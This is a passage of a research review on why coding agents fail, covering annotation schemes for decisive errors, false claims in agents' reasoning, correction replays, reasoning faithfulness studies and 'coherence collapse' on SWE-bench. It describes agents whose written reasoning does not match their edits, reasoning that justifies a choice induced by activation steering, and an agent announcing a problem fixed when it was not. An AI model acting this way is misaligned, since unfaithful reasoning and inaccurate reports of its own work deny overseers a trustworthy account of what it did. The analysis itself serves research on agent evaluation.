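At step 2, the agent wrote that it seemed to lack `sudo` privileges. It then issued a line with two commands, the first to create the directory without `sudo` and the second to create the group with it. This again produced an error that `sudo` was not found. The shell runs the second command on such a line only if the first succeeds, so the error showed that the directory now existed. At step 3, the agent nevertheless wrote that it lacked permission to create `/srv/shared`, and moved to a temporary directory. It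 eventually built everything under its own home directory, with the right permissions but in the wrong location.

Zhao and colleagues mark step 2 as the decisive error and classify it as a false premise. It would fit their definition of output misreading just as well, since the agent misinterpreted an error message.

Under the rules in *TrajAudit*, step 3 is the decisive step. At step 2, the agent says only that it "seems" to lack privileges, and its next attempt at the directory is correct. It commits to the false belief at step 3, when it abandons `/srv`.

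Tracing backward from the wrong location leads to the move at step 3, and then to the misread message at step 2. The trace stops at step 2 if that step counts as an error, and at step 3 otherwise. At step 2 the agent's belief was wrong, but half of its action was right. The guidelines for *CodeTracer* require annotators to treat ambiguous steps, such as a partly correct patch, as incorrect, which favours step 2.

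The three sets of rules differ by one step here but lead to the same error. The agent held a false belief and acted on it consistently. In a bug-fixing task, this would be a wrong diagnosis followed by edits that match it.

The clearest mismatch between thought and action comes at step 4. The agent writes that it will create the group and the users without `sudo`, but the printed command calls `sudo` three times. (The command is identical to the one at step 3, so this could be a copying error in the figure.) The run had already gone wrong before step 4, so step 4 would not be the decisive step under any of the schemes. *CodeTracer*'s additional list of incorrect steps might include it, but the list would not record that the command contradicted the thought.

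### Where a divergence would fall among the labels

The table shows where each form of divergence would most likely fall under the published definitions, assuming the annotators had already chosen the step where it occurs as decisive.

| What happened | *TrajAudit* | *CodeTracer* | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent dropped a correct diagnosis | Execution error | No clear match | Specification neglect if the task named the missing part, otherwise unclear |
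| The agent silently switched to a wrong cause | Reasoning error | Incorrect hypothesis | False premise, or ignored signal if the log already refuted the new cause |
| An edit contradicted a correct diagnosis | Execution error | Edit in the wrong place, at best | Capability limitation, at best |
| The agent faithfully implemented a wrong diagnosis | Reasoning error | Incorrect hypothesis | False premise |
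| The agent made a slip in the right edit | Execution error | No clear match | Capability limitation |

All three schemes hide silent revision more completely than the other forms. They would give it the same label as a plain wrong diagnosis, because they record what the agent believed at the decisive step but not what it believed earlier. If an agent correctly blamed the cache at step 4 and then wrongly blamed an old file at step 8, the annotation would show only the wrong belief.

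The distinction between reasoning and execution in *TrajAudit* is the most promising, since an execution error requires correct reasoning beforehand. Execution errors could therefore include cases where the agent contradicted or dropped its diagnosis, but a researcher would have to read the written justifications to separate these from misspelled names and other slips. The scheme also has no obvious category for cases where the diagnosis was wrong and the edit departed from it.

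Once annotators have found the decisive step, they could copy out the agent's latest stated diagnosis and note whether the edit follows from it. This would take little extra work, but it would catch only the divergences that decided a run. To measure how often divergence leads to failure, annotators would also need to check the 71% of successful runs in which Zhao and colleagues found an error that the agent recovered from.

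### Hindsight and model-written drafts

Hindsight bias is a risk in all three studies. People who know that a decision ended badly tend to judge it as more obviously wrong than it looked at the time, and the annotators know that the run failed and must find a step to blame. A single early mistake that accounts for everything after it is a more satisfying explanation than a series of small misjudgements, and the instruction to find the start of the chain encourages annotators to look for an early mistake. The early median of step 7 could partly reflect this.

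Successful runs also contain errors, so whether an error is marked as decisive depends heavily on the run's outcome. Two agents may make the same false assumption at step 7, and one may notice it at step 12. Only the other agent's assumption will be marked as decisive, although nothing at step 7 distinguished the two. Zhao and colleagues report that the agent responded to at least one error signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. On that evidence, the later failure to react could be called decisive just as reasonably as the original mistake.

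Lock-in is the point after which no recovery occurred, so it can only be identified in hindsight. Zhao and colleagues say they do not know whether recovery was impossible. In the website run, the agent could presumably still have moved its finished pages into the repository at step 23, 17 steps after the labelled lock-in.

Besides knowing the outcome, each annotator for *CodeTracer* had the reference solution and read all 15 runs of the same task, one for each combination of model and scaffold. This makes real errors easier to recognise, but it may also lead annotators to fault an agent for leaving a route that worked in other runs, even if its own route could have worked too. Under the paper's prompt for model judges, an action is incorrect only if it was wrong "given the evidence available at that time". This is a sensible safeguard, but the published guidelines for the human annotators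 don't include it.

High agreement does not rule out hindsight bias, because both annotators know the outcome and may be misled in the same way. A better test would be to show annotators partial logs from both failed and successful runs, without telling them how each run ended. If they still flagged the same early steps, hindsight would have had little effect on the original labels.

Zhao and colleagues did something similar with a model, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read the beginnings of 600 runs, half of which failed, and judge whether each had already passed lock-in. Its positive judgments were right 82% of the time, but it detected only 18.2% of the cases when given just the name of the task, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than one in ten failures before lock-in. Many of these errors may be recognisable only in hindsight, or the model may be a poor judge.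 Testing human readers who don't know the outcome could help settle which.

The same study raises a separate concern because Claude Opus 4.6 drafted every annotation, with supporting evidence. Two people then reviewed the full run and finalised the labels independently. Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels, with 0.83 for root causes and at least 0.94 for the three points in time. The timing figure is a weighted kappa, which usually gives partial credit for near misses, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.78 in *TrajAudit* or the 0.73 in *CodeTracer*.

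More importantly, both reviewers started from the same draft. A plausible draft can anchor reviewers, who then look for reasons to accept the suggested step and pay less attention to others. If each reviewer independently left the suggested step unchanged in 90% of runs, they would agree in at least 81% of runs, even if every draft were wrong. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers changed a draft, which would be the simplest indication of how carefully they checked.

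A stronger check would be to have other annotators label a sample of the runs from scratch. If their labels matched the reviewed drafts as closely as they matched one another, anchoring would be a minor concern. Agreement still wouldn't show whether the chosen step caused the run to fail, which researchers can test more directly by restarting the agent from the steps before and after it.

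## Checking the agent's claims about the bug and tracing them to the patch

An agent that misreads the code and edits accordingly is still following its diagnosis, even if the patch is bad. Researchers therefore need to know how many incorrect patches come from false beliefs before they can judge how many might come from divergence. Wang and colleagues looked for false beliefs by checking each statement in the agent's written reasoning against the code. They studied 400 runs, in which four models each worked on the same 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks in the mini-swe-agent scaffold. All 400 runs ended with a submitted patch, and 188 failed.

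### Extracting and checking claims

GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, read the reasoning one step at a time and extracted every statement about the task that someone could check without knowing what the agent had edited. It did not see the reference patch or the test results, so this stage avoids the hindsight that can affect decisive-step labels. It sorted the statements into four types.

| What the claim is about | Example | Share of claims | Refuted |
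|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | A library setting expects a function that converts text to the desired type | 43.9% | 13.5% |
| Gap between code and task | `run` discards a result that it must return | 2.3% | At least 10.2% |
| Requirement | The parser must raise an error when it receives no command | 31.9% | 5.5% |
| Fix mechanism | Searching the patterns in reverse order gives the newest value precedence | 22.0% | 14.7% |

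Gap claims are the closest to what an agent would write as its diagnosis. Two of the researchers checked 2,149 extracted claims and found that 93.3% were extracted and sorted correctly.

A second agent, also running on GPT-5.6 Luna, tested each claim in a fresh copy of the original repository. It could run code and read library documentation, and it had to cite evidence before supporting or refuting a claim. It refuted 8,540 of the 76,537 claims (11.2%) and left 7.1% undecided. The researchers reviewed 896 of the refuted claims and agreed that 86.3% were false. Scaling down the refuted share accordingly gives their estimate that at least 9.6% of claims are false, or roughly 18 of the 191 in an average run. This is a minimum because nobody searched for false claims the agent missed. The rates by type in the table average about 11.2%, so they still include claims the agent wrongly refuted.

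The agents understood the requirements better than the code. SWE-bench Pro describes the required behaviour in detail, so an agent can often take a requirement straight from the task text, but it has to infer how the code behaves from the parts it has read. When it makes a claim about a fix mechanism, it is predicting the behaviour of code that does not exist yet. The agents misstated what the right object does in 53.3% of the confirmed faulty claims and named a wrong or nonexistent object in only 11.3%.

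For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to make the program Flipt reject invalid settings for its Redis cache. It added a validation method to those settings, which followed from its mistaken claim that the configuration loader would call the method. The loader validates only the top-level sections of the configuration, so nothing called the method and Flipt kept accepting invalid settings.

### From a faulty claim to a defect in the patch

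False claims are too common to explain failure on their own. Wang and colleagues found at least one in 205 of the 212 resolved runs (96.7%). Failed runs contained more of them, an average of 25.2 compared with 17.9 in resolved runs, but mainly because the agents made more claims overall in those runs. On the 38 tasks that some models resolved and others did not, the share of faulty claims was 1.9 percentage points higher in the failed runs (95% interval −0.2 to 4.0).

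Many false claims do no harm because the patch does not rely on them or because the agent discovers the mistake. In a run on qutebrowser, Qwen3.8 assumed that the Qt library treats versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, then corrected itself when its own check failed.

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the defects to find the claims that mattered. Two of them split the 188 failed runs. For each run, one researcher wrote a corrective edit that made the agent's patch pass every test and meet the written requirements, then read the agent's complete reasoning to find false claims behind the defects. They called a false claim a "key faulty claim" if correcting it would have given the agent a chance to avoid the defect. They found 182 key faulty claims in 127 runs, or 67.6% of the failures. Only about one in 26 of the faulty claims in failed runs was key.

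The key claims included 69 about the original code, 61 about requirements and 50 about fix mechanisms. Only two were gap claims, the kind closest to a diagnosis. The agents were therefore more often wrong about how the code works, what the task requires or what the fix would achieve.

"A chance to avoid the defect" is a lenient test, and the study reports agreement figures for extracting and refuting claims but not for this stage. Even so, the result leaves considerably less room for edits to depart from the agent's reasoning. About two thirds of the incorrect patches contain at least one defect that fits something false the agent had written, so for that defect the edit and the reasoning agree, as they did in Flipt.

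In the 127 runs, on average, only 40.1% of the lines changed in the corrective edits addressed key faulty claims. The remaining lines repaired defects for which the researchers had found no false claim, and some of those defects could be divergences between the agent's diagnosis and its edits.

The method can also mistake a divergence for a false belief. The constructed log contains all three forms of divergence, yet it would probably count among the 127. At step 6, the agent wrote that `total` should add everything up from scratch, but an existing test requires `total` to reuse its saved figure. An annotator could therefore treat the statement as a false claim about the requirements and link it to the defect in `total`. But the agent had read that test at step 4 and called `total` correct. Annotators check only whether a claim is false, so they would not record that it contradicts what the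 agent wrote earlier.

### The 61 runs without a linked claim

In the other 61 failed runs, the researchers found no false claim that led directly to a defect. These runs are possible cases of divergence, but the two that Wang and colleagues describe in detail show why not all of them can be counted.

In a run on the music server Navidrome, Qwen3.6 wrote part of its patch by hand in diff format. The header gave the length as 77 lines, but 81 followed, so the submitted file was missing its end and the program no longer compiled. The same file had compiled in the agent's environment. This is a slip, because the agent's reasoning and its intended code may both have been right.

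A run on Open Library is closer to a divergence. DeepSeek-V3.2 was moving a group of functions into a new module and listed `solr_update` among them. It deleted the function from the old module and changed the import to the new one, but never added the function there. Under a strict definition, dropping this part of its stated plan is still a slip, because the plan concerned where to put code, not the cause of a bug. An annotator who counted any abandoned conclusion would call it a divergence.

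Wang and colleagues also write that some of the defects are in edits the reasoning never discusses and others are in edits that contradict it, but they do not count either group. A run could also be among the 61 because the agent never considered a requirement and so made no claim about it, because the author missed a false claim in a very long text, or because a faulty test rejected a working fix, as happens in a sizeable share of SWE-bench Pro tasks.

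The rules for extracting claims leave out some of the most useful evidence. They exclude anything the agent writes about its own implementation, because it cannot be checked against the original repository. They also exclude sentences where the agent simply says what it intends to edit. In the constructed log, "The reported problem is gone" at step 9 would not count as a claim, even though the agent uses it to move on from `import_csv`. An agent that has departed from its diagnosis is likely to reveal this when it describes what its edit does. Checking such descriptions would require a copy of the code at each step.

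For future work, Wang and colleagues propose tracing each part of the patch back to the reasoning behind it, and each conclusion in the reasoning forward to the patch. This would reveal undisclosed edits, which have no reasoning behind them, and dropped conclusions, which have no matching edit. Li and colleagues' system, RETRACE, already compares a finished patch with the repair that the agent's reasoning led to.

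Existing tools can do part of the work of tracing a patch back to the agent's reasoning. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, replay a run to find the step at which the agent wrote each block of the final patch, then revert the block and rerun the tests to see whether the patch needs it. On SWE-bench Verified, 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch were unnecessary, and 89% of those changed the program's behaviour. The agent may have explained an unnecessary block at length, so these figures do not measure undisclosed edits. But an annotator who knew which step produced a block would know which reasoning to compare it with.

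### What the corrected replays can prove

To confirm the links between claims and defects, Wang and colleagues replayed each of the 127 runs to just before submission, then sent the agent a message that corrected a key faulty claim and asked it to revise its patch. In a run on the automation tool Ansible, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had assumed that whenever a search for a firewall rule fails, the program must also check that the rule's chain, the list it belongs to, exists. The researchers told the agent that only user-defined chains need this second check. The agent removed the check for built-in chains, and the new patch passed every test.

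The researchers corrected each of the 182 claims in a separate replay. They also replayed each run once with a single message correcting all of that run's key faulty claims.

| Outcome | One claim corrected (182 replays) | All key claims corrected (127 replays) |
|---|---|---|
| Linked defect fixed | 162 (89.0%) | Not reported |
| More tests passed | 34 (18.7%) | 37 (19.7% of the 188 failed runs) |
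| Task resolved | 21 (11.5%) | 22 (11.7% of the 188 failed runs) |

The two percentages for resolved tasks are nearly equal by coincidence. The 11.5% is a share of single corrections, while the 11.7% is 22 successes out of all failed runs, including the 61 that had nothing to correct. Those 22 successes are 17.3% of the 127 runs that received a message.

Fixing the linked defect usually did not make the run pass, partly because other defects remained and partly because the tests did not cover the repaired behaviour. In the forum software NodeBB, for example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. It guessed that the comparison should be case-sensitive, but NodeBB converts tags to lower case before it stores them, so any user could create the reserved tag `locked` by typing it in capitals. No test checks for this. A key faulty claim therefore explains a defect,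 but not necessarily the one that made the run fail. Even when a run had only one such claim, correcting it resolved just 12 of 80 runs.

The 89.0% also depends on personal judgement, because the author who identified each claim also decided whether the new patch fixed the defect. The tests are an independent check, but their results did not improve in 129 of the 162 successful corrections.

The agents changed their patches where and how the corrections indicated, and Wang and colleagues conclude from this that the claims caused the defects. The revisions were small, with a median of 13 lines against 101 in the original patches, so the agents were responding to the content of the corrections. But a correction that supplies the missing fact often makes the necessary change obvious, and an agent can act on it whatever caused the defect. In the constructed log, a reminder that `total` must reuse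 its saved figure would probably lead the agent to restore that behaviour. Yet ignorance of this fact did not cause the defect, because the agent had read the relevant test at step 4.

Wang and colleagues report no control in which a neutral message asks the agent to revise its patch without supplying a correction, so their results don't show how many defects the agent would repair just by looking again. Such a request might well prompt edits. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini was asked to fix bugs that did not exist and correctly left the code alone only 62% to 66% of the time, depending on its reasoning effort. But without the correction, an agent would have to find the defect itself, so it would probably repair far fewer than 89% of the defects. *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics* (Wu, Yu and Yin, 2026) uses controls of this kind in a case study of code repair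 to separate the effect of outside feedback from that of further revision by the model alone.

However, a neutral control would not establish where the defect came from, because it removes the useful information along with the correction. The 61 runs without a linked claim are a better comparison. Researchers could send those agents a true statement relevant to each defect and ask for a revision. If the agents then fixed about 89% of the defects, a successful correction would be weak evidence that a false belief had produced the original edit.

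Correcting the claim before the agent makes the edit would be even more direct. Wang and colleagues avoided this because the final patch might then differ too much from the original to compare the two. Their replay works well for testing whether an agent can repair a known defect late in a run, but less well for explaining how the defect arose.

In about half of the 20 corrections that did not work, the agent left the defective code untouched, and in three of these DeepSeek-V3.2 resubmitted an identical patch. These agents were given the correct fact immediately before they submitted. If any of them accepted the correction in its reasoning and then ignored it in its edits, that would be a clear divergence, but the study does not report what they wrote.

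### Whether written reasoning drives the edit

A false claim can also match a defect without causing it if the model settled on the edit first and then wrote the claim to justify it. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the model's action. Wang and colleagues treat the models as black boxes and do not test whether their reasoning is faithful.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) give some reason for concern. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of two small reasoning models to predict whether the model would call a tool. Before the model had written any reasoning, the classifier predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 on both benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of these decisions may simply be easy to guess from the request.

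The researchers therefore also altered the activations to push the model towards or away from calling a tool. In one example, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool was one that set the volume. The unaltered model replied that it could not play music. The altered model also wrote that the request was about playing music, but then treated the volume tool as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100. Its reasoning justified a choice that the researchers had induced.

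*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) found that reasoning can also steer the action in two small Qwen models. The agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. The researchers created pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then gave the model the reasoning it had written for the other history. Neither model ever moved the locked file when it kept the reasoning it had written for that history. With the reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, about as often as each did when the file was unlocked. When the file's lock status had changed during the run, only Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning closely.

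Editing only the sentences about the lock changed the move in just one pair. The models apparently followed the conclusion and plan in their reasoning more than any single factual statement. If coding agents behave similarly, one false claim among the 191 in an average run may have little influence on the edit, even if the edit is consistent with the claim. The corrections in the replay study may have had more influence because they were given as instructions from a user.

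Both experiments involve much simpler decisions than fixing a bug. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) includes programming problems, but the model answers each one in a single turn. Han and colleagues inserted a flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning. To count as faithful, the model had to respond to the argument in its reasoning or its answer, and explain any change of position. Across 12 open-weight reasoning models, 50.3% of cases met this standard. In code generation, only 24.2% did, the lowest rate of seven task types. Some models gave answers that departed from the flawed reasoning without explanation, which Han and colleagues call silent corrections. These resemble silent revisions by a coding agent.

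The figure for code may exaggerate the problem. Han and colleagues used test results to decide which position the final code reflected, so a model that reasoned correctly but then made a coding mistake could count as unfaithful. The flawed arguments also came from another model, and a model may abandon an argument it was given more readily than one it developed itself.

When a coding agent's edit does not match its diagnosis, the agent may have started from the diagnosis and then departed from it, or the diagnosis may never have influenced the edit. The log can look the same in both cases, but the remedy differs. Reminding the agent of its diagnosis could help if the agent lost track of it, but would probably do little if the diagnosis never influenced the edit.

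## Finding correct edits that the agent later undoes

An agent may write the correct fix partway through a run and undo it before submitting. To find such a fix, researchers have to compare the edits made during the run with the reference patch. They can't find it by checking the agent's claims about the bug or its final patch, which contains only the edits that were kept.

A 2026 study makes this comparison using 16,758 trajectories from seven models, two from OpenAI's GPT-5 family and five from the Qwen3 family. The models ran in the scaffolds SWE-agent, OpenHands and LiveSWEAgent. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and from PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. The researchers use the term "coherence collapse" for runs in which the agent reaches the right code and then overwrites it, or keeps changing it without getting closer to a fix.

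### Recall against the reference patch

The researchers first measure how much of the relevant code the agent reached. Let G be the set of files or functions that the reference patch changes, and A the set that the agent viewed or edited. Recall is the share of G that also appears in A:

R = |G ∩ A| / |G|

They calculate recall separately for the files the agent opened, the functions it read and the functions it edited. They then put each failed run in the first group in this table whose condition it meets.

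| Group | Condition | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search | File recall below 0.5 | The agent did not open most of the right files |
| Read | Reading recall below 0.5 | It opened the files but did not read most of the right functions |
| Edit target | Editing recall below 0.5 | It read the functions but did not edit most of them |
| Edit quality | All three at least 0.5 | It edited at least half of the right functions, and the patch still failed |

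Suppose the reference patch for the bookkeeping task in the constructed log changes two functions in one file, `add` and `import_csv`. The agent opened the file and read both functions, so its file recall is 1/1 and its reading recall is 2/2. It edited `add`, `total` and `load` but not `import_csv`, so its editing recall is 1/2. That is just enough to classify the run as an edit-quality failure, even though the agent never acted on half of its diagnosis. The unnecessary edits to `total` and `load` don't affect the classification, because recall doesn't count them.

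With a threshold of 0.7, the same run would be an edit-target failure. Edit quality remained the largest group for the five stronger models on SWE-bench Verified when the threshold was 0.3 or 0.7.

The next table shows the share of each model's failed SWE-agent runs that were edit-quality failures.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 31% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69% | 33% |
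| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67% | 21% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, stronger models fail mainly after they have found the right code. The paper concludes that this is true of stronger models in general, but on PolyBench, GPT-5's most common failure was opening the right files without reading the right functions.

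Part of the difference could come from flaws in SWE-bench Verified. When a faulty test rejects a working fix, the run looks like an edit-quality failure because the agent edited the right functions. Models whose training data included the tasks may also have memorized where the fix belongs.

### Finding the right place is not enough

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared the final patches of OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus with the reference patches. The ranges below cover all three agents on SWE-bench Verified.

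| The final patch touches | Resolved runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every file in the reference patch | 92–96% | 59–67% |
| Every function in the reference patch | 28–32% | 14–16% |
| Every changed block of lines, exactly | 5–8% | 0–1% |

They conclude that perfect localisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark, 76 final patches changed exactly the same blocks of lines as the developers' fix. Of these, 67 resolved the task and 9 failed. The other 1,091 resolved runs had at least one block in a different place from the developers' fix.

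Pylint had a bug that made it ignore the user's exclusion settings when it searched folders recursively. According to Majgaonkar and colleagues, SWE-agent reproduced the bug and reasoned about it correctly, but its first edit made pylint skip every file. The agent had not changed the function that collects files so that it could read the settings. The edit was a faulty attempt to carry out the diagnosis.

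The two studies differ on how often agents edit the right functions. In the study of 16,758 trajectories, only 8.6% of resolved runs had an editing recall below 0.8. If a reference patch changes four functions or fewer, a recall of at least 0.8 means the agent edited all of them. Reference patches on SWE-bench Verified change 2.1 functions on average, so the agent must have edited every one in most resolved runs. But Majgaonkar and colleagues found that less than a third of resolved patches changed all the functions in the reference patch.

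The coherence-collapse researchers count edits made at any point in the run, while Majgaonkar and colleagues count only those in the final patch. The two studies also use different models. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap, so the two programs probably match functions in different ways. The shares of 65% to 69% may therefore depend heavily on the matching method.

### Sorting the 914 edit-quality failures

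The SWE-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified include 914 edit-quality failures. The researchers' program calculates how many of the lines that the reference patch deletes also appear in the agent's edits, and how much of the patch's added code the agent reproduced. It also counts the agent's text-replacement edits to the reference files, then gives each run the first label that fits.

| Order | Condition | Label |
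|---|---|---|
| 1 | No replacement edits to a reference file | Understood But No Edit |
| 2 | More than half of the deleted lines and more than half of the added code match | Near-Correct Corrupted |
| 3 | More than half of the deleted lines match, but only 20% to 50% of the added code | Wrong logic, wrong call or missing case |
| 4 | Between 30% and 50% of the deleted lines match | Incomplete fix or partial understanding |
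| 5 | Three or more replacement edits to reference files | Confused Thrashing |
| 6 | Anything else | Wrong branch, wrong call or wrong function |

Confused Thrashing accounts for 29.1% of the failures (about 266 runs) and Near-Correct Corrupted for 10.6% (97 runs). Together they make up coherence collapse, the largest theme at 39.7%. Errors in the logic of the fix account for another 33.0%, and edits to the wrong function in the right file for 17.6%. Understood But No Edit accounts for 1.8% (about 16 runs).

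The conditions are looser than the names suggest. For Near-Correct Corrupted, the program checks that the agent wrote something similar to the reference patch and that the run failed, but not that a later edit caused the failure. When the researchers compared the 97 runs with the reference patches block by block, they found 5 exact matches, 25 near matches, 66 partial matches and 1 that was different. In many of the partial matches, the agent may never have had a working fix.

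Confused Thrashing is also broad, because an agent that steadily builds a different fix in three edits can meet its condition. The constructed log would probably get this label too. The agent edited the file at least four times and never touched the faulty line in `import_csv`. If that is the only line the reference patch deletes, none of the deleted lines match and the run reaches the fifth rule. The label would then cover a dropped diagnosis, a contradictory edit and a silent revision without distinguishing them.

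To test the rules, a second author labelled 100 of the failures without seeing the program's answers. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.80 with three classes (coherence collapse, failure to edit and everything else). It fell to 0.71 with five classes, including Near-Correct Corrupted and Confused Thrashing as separate classes, and to 0.68 with six. In all ten disagreements over the three broad classes, the second author chose coherence collapse and the program did not. The program may therefore undercount coherence collapse, and the true share could be closer to half.

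This agreement doesn't show that the labels describe what the agent believed, because neither the second author nor the program compared edits with the agent's stated diagnosis. The second author worked from the agent's actions, their results and the reference patch, and the program only compares edits with the reference patch.

The word "understood" in Understood But No Edit is therefore an inference from the agent having read the right file. The researchers examined ten such runs from the Python part of PolyBench. In four, the agent viewed the file several times, wrote only scripts to reproduce the bug, and submitted an empty or unrelated patch. In the other six, it read the file closely but decided that the fix belonged in a neighbouring module. One of these agents was fixing Django's `bulk_create` function but edited PostgreSQL-specific code instead. Its edit may have followed from a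 wrong diagnosis, in which case the agent didn't understand the bug and its edit was consistent with what it believed.

These ten runs should not be among the edit-quality failures, since that group requires the agent to have edited at least half of the right functions. An agent could satisfy both rules by changing the functions with a shell command, which the count of replacement edits would miss. That cannot explain an empty patch or an edit to a different module, unless the agent later reversed the change. More likely, the function matching is sometimes wrong. The PolyBench counts are also inconsistent, since the published percentages imply about 379 edit-quality failures but the researchers classify 455.

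### A slip, a change of idea and an unfinished fix

The clearest case of a lost fix is django-15277, which Qwen3-32B attempted. Django was adding a length check to text fields that had no maximum length, and the fix was to skip the check for those fields. At turn 34, the agent made exactly the same change as the developers. Fourteen steps later, it tried to make the fix again by replacing a larger block of code. The replacement left out a neighbouring line that stores the field's collation (its rule for comparing and sorting text), which broke the creation of text fields.

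The agent's idea had not changed, so the later edit was a slip. But the slip doesn't fully explain the failure, because the submitted patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug. If the agent had only deleted the collation line, the patch would have shown the deletion. The researchers say that the source edits "cancelled out or broke the build", so the agent may or may not have later removed the whole fix on purpose. If it did, and then submitted without restoring the fix, it also abandoned its diagnosis.

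The match at turn 34 doesn't prove that the agent diagnosed the bug correctly either. The agent could easily have worked out a two-line change, but it might also have remembered or copied the developers' fix. In that case it might not have known why the fix worked, and could undo it without contradicting anything it believed.

The bug in django-11848 concerned two-digit years in web dates. Django placed every year below 70 in the 2000s and the rest in the 1900s, whereas the developers' fix works out the century from the current date. At turn 22, GPT-5 replaced the old rule with code that extracted the month and day. At turn 28, it undid that edit and rewrote how the year was read, but left out the rule for choosing a century. Its next two edits, at turns 34 and 42, failed because the text they were meant to replace was no longer in the file. The final patch changed only a file that handles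 database migrations.

The program labels this run Confused Thrashing. That label requires at least three edits, and only two changed the file, so the program must have also counted the two failed attempts. The run is an edit-quality failure because the researchers count edits the agent later discarded, which is how a run can "edit the right function" and end with a patch to an unrelated file.

What GPT-5 wrote when it turned to the migration code would show whether it announced this revision or made it silently. The jump from web dates to database migrations is so odd that the patch may belong to a different run, which is also worth checking.

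One of the researchers' experiments suggests that agents may leave the right code partly because they are unsure of it. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that the reference patch changes, the researchers told it that the file was relevant. This raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 4.6 percentage points, from 66.0%. The researchers then used a vote instead of the reference patch, confirming a file if at least three of the other six models had opened it on the same task. The rate rose by 3.0 points, with 39 tasks gained and 24 lost, but chance could explain a difference of that size (p = 0.08).

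In their third example, matplotlib-20859, GPT-5 made its mistake while completing a partial fix, rather than by undoing a correct one. Matplotlib could not attach a legend to a subfigure because its type check accepted only `Figure` objects. The developers imported the broader class `FigureBase` and used it in the check. GPT-5 changed the import at turn 48 and the check at turn 70, but at turn 70 it also attached the legend to the wrong object. The researchers write that the import change alone would have been enough, but it left the check referring to `Figure`, which the file no longer imported.

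### Saving a patch when its tests pass

If agents do destroy working fixes, a scaffold could save each version that passes its tests and submit a saved one at the end. The researchers call this edit-commit checkpointing. To show that it could work, they ran the five edits that exactly matched the reference patch through the benchmark's tests, and all five passed.

This result was nearly certain in advance, since the reference patch has to pass those tests. It shows that agents sometimes write a complete fix and then undo it, but not that this happens often. The five runs are 0.5% of the 914 failures. The researchers could not establish whether the 25 near matches also pass, because of errors in reconstructing the patches. Even if they all did, keeping all 30 fixes would resolve 30 more runs out of about 3,500, which would raise the average success rate by less than one percentage point.

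The researchers also did not test a checkpoint that an agent could use. They describe the trigger as passing the "existing test suite", but their cost estimate assumes that the scaffold runs the tests that failed on the original code after each edit near the developers' fix. The agent has access to neither those tests nor the location of the fix. The tests it has mostly pass before it changes anything, so a checkpoint based on them would save almost any edit that doesn't break them.

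Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, evaluated a checkpoint rule that uses only tests the agent ran itself. They recorded about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified tasks and used the hidden tests to score patches from different points in each run. The rule is applied after a run finishes. If the agent changed its patch after its last passing test run, the rule submits the version that passed.

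For Qwen3.6-27B, this raised the success rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. In one set of runs, the gain first appeared to be 1.3 points, mostly because of a scoring error. When an agent had staged its changes in Git, the scoring program could treat its final patch as empty, which made a fix the agent had kept look lost. The django-15277 submission, which had no source changes, is worth checking for a similar error.

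DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained more, 2.6 points on 115 tasks, although the gain ranged from 0.9 to 3.9 points depending on how Yang and colleagues defined the submitted patch. The changes this model made after its tests had passed broke more patches than they repaired.

Some agents would resolve fewer tasks if they stopped at the first version that passes. In 386 SWE-agent runs, Qwen3.6-27B turned 24 failing patches into working ones after the first passing test run and broke only 3 working ones. Keeping the patch from that first pass would therefore have resolved 21 fewer tasks, a drop of 5.4 percentage points.

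The study of coherence collapse could not have detected this benefit, because it classifies only failed runs. When a later edit fixes a bad patch, the run succeeds and is left out of the sample of 914. Counting damaging edits in failed runs therefore gives little evidence about whether agents should stop editing sooner.

The agent's own tests are also unreliable evidence that a fix is right. In about 30% of the runs where a self-test passed, the hidden tests failed. Even when Qwen3.6-27B ran the file or module that contained the hidden tests, 28% of its patches failed them, because the agent had only the old version of those tests.

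A scaffold can instead generate a new test for the reported bug. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a gate that runs each candidate patch against such a test. Because the generated test may be wrong, the prompt describes a failure as feedback, "not an absolute veto", and allows the agent to submit the patch anyway. A checkpoint triggered by generated tests would need similar caution, because a patch could pass a test based on the same mistaken diagnosis.

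Without a checkpoint, agents may seldom return to an earlier fix. *TraceML* (2026) examines agents that develop machine-learning models over many hours. These agents often recovered after their score dropped (OpenAI's Codex did in 89% of cases), but almost always by changing the current solution rather than returning to an earlier one. Fixing a bug is a much shorter task, so agents may behave differently there.

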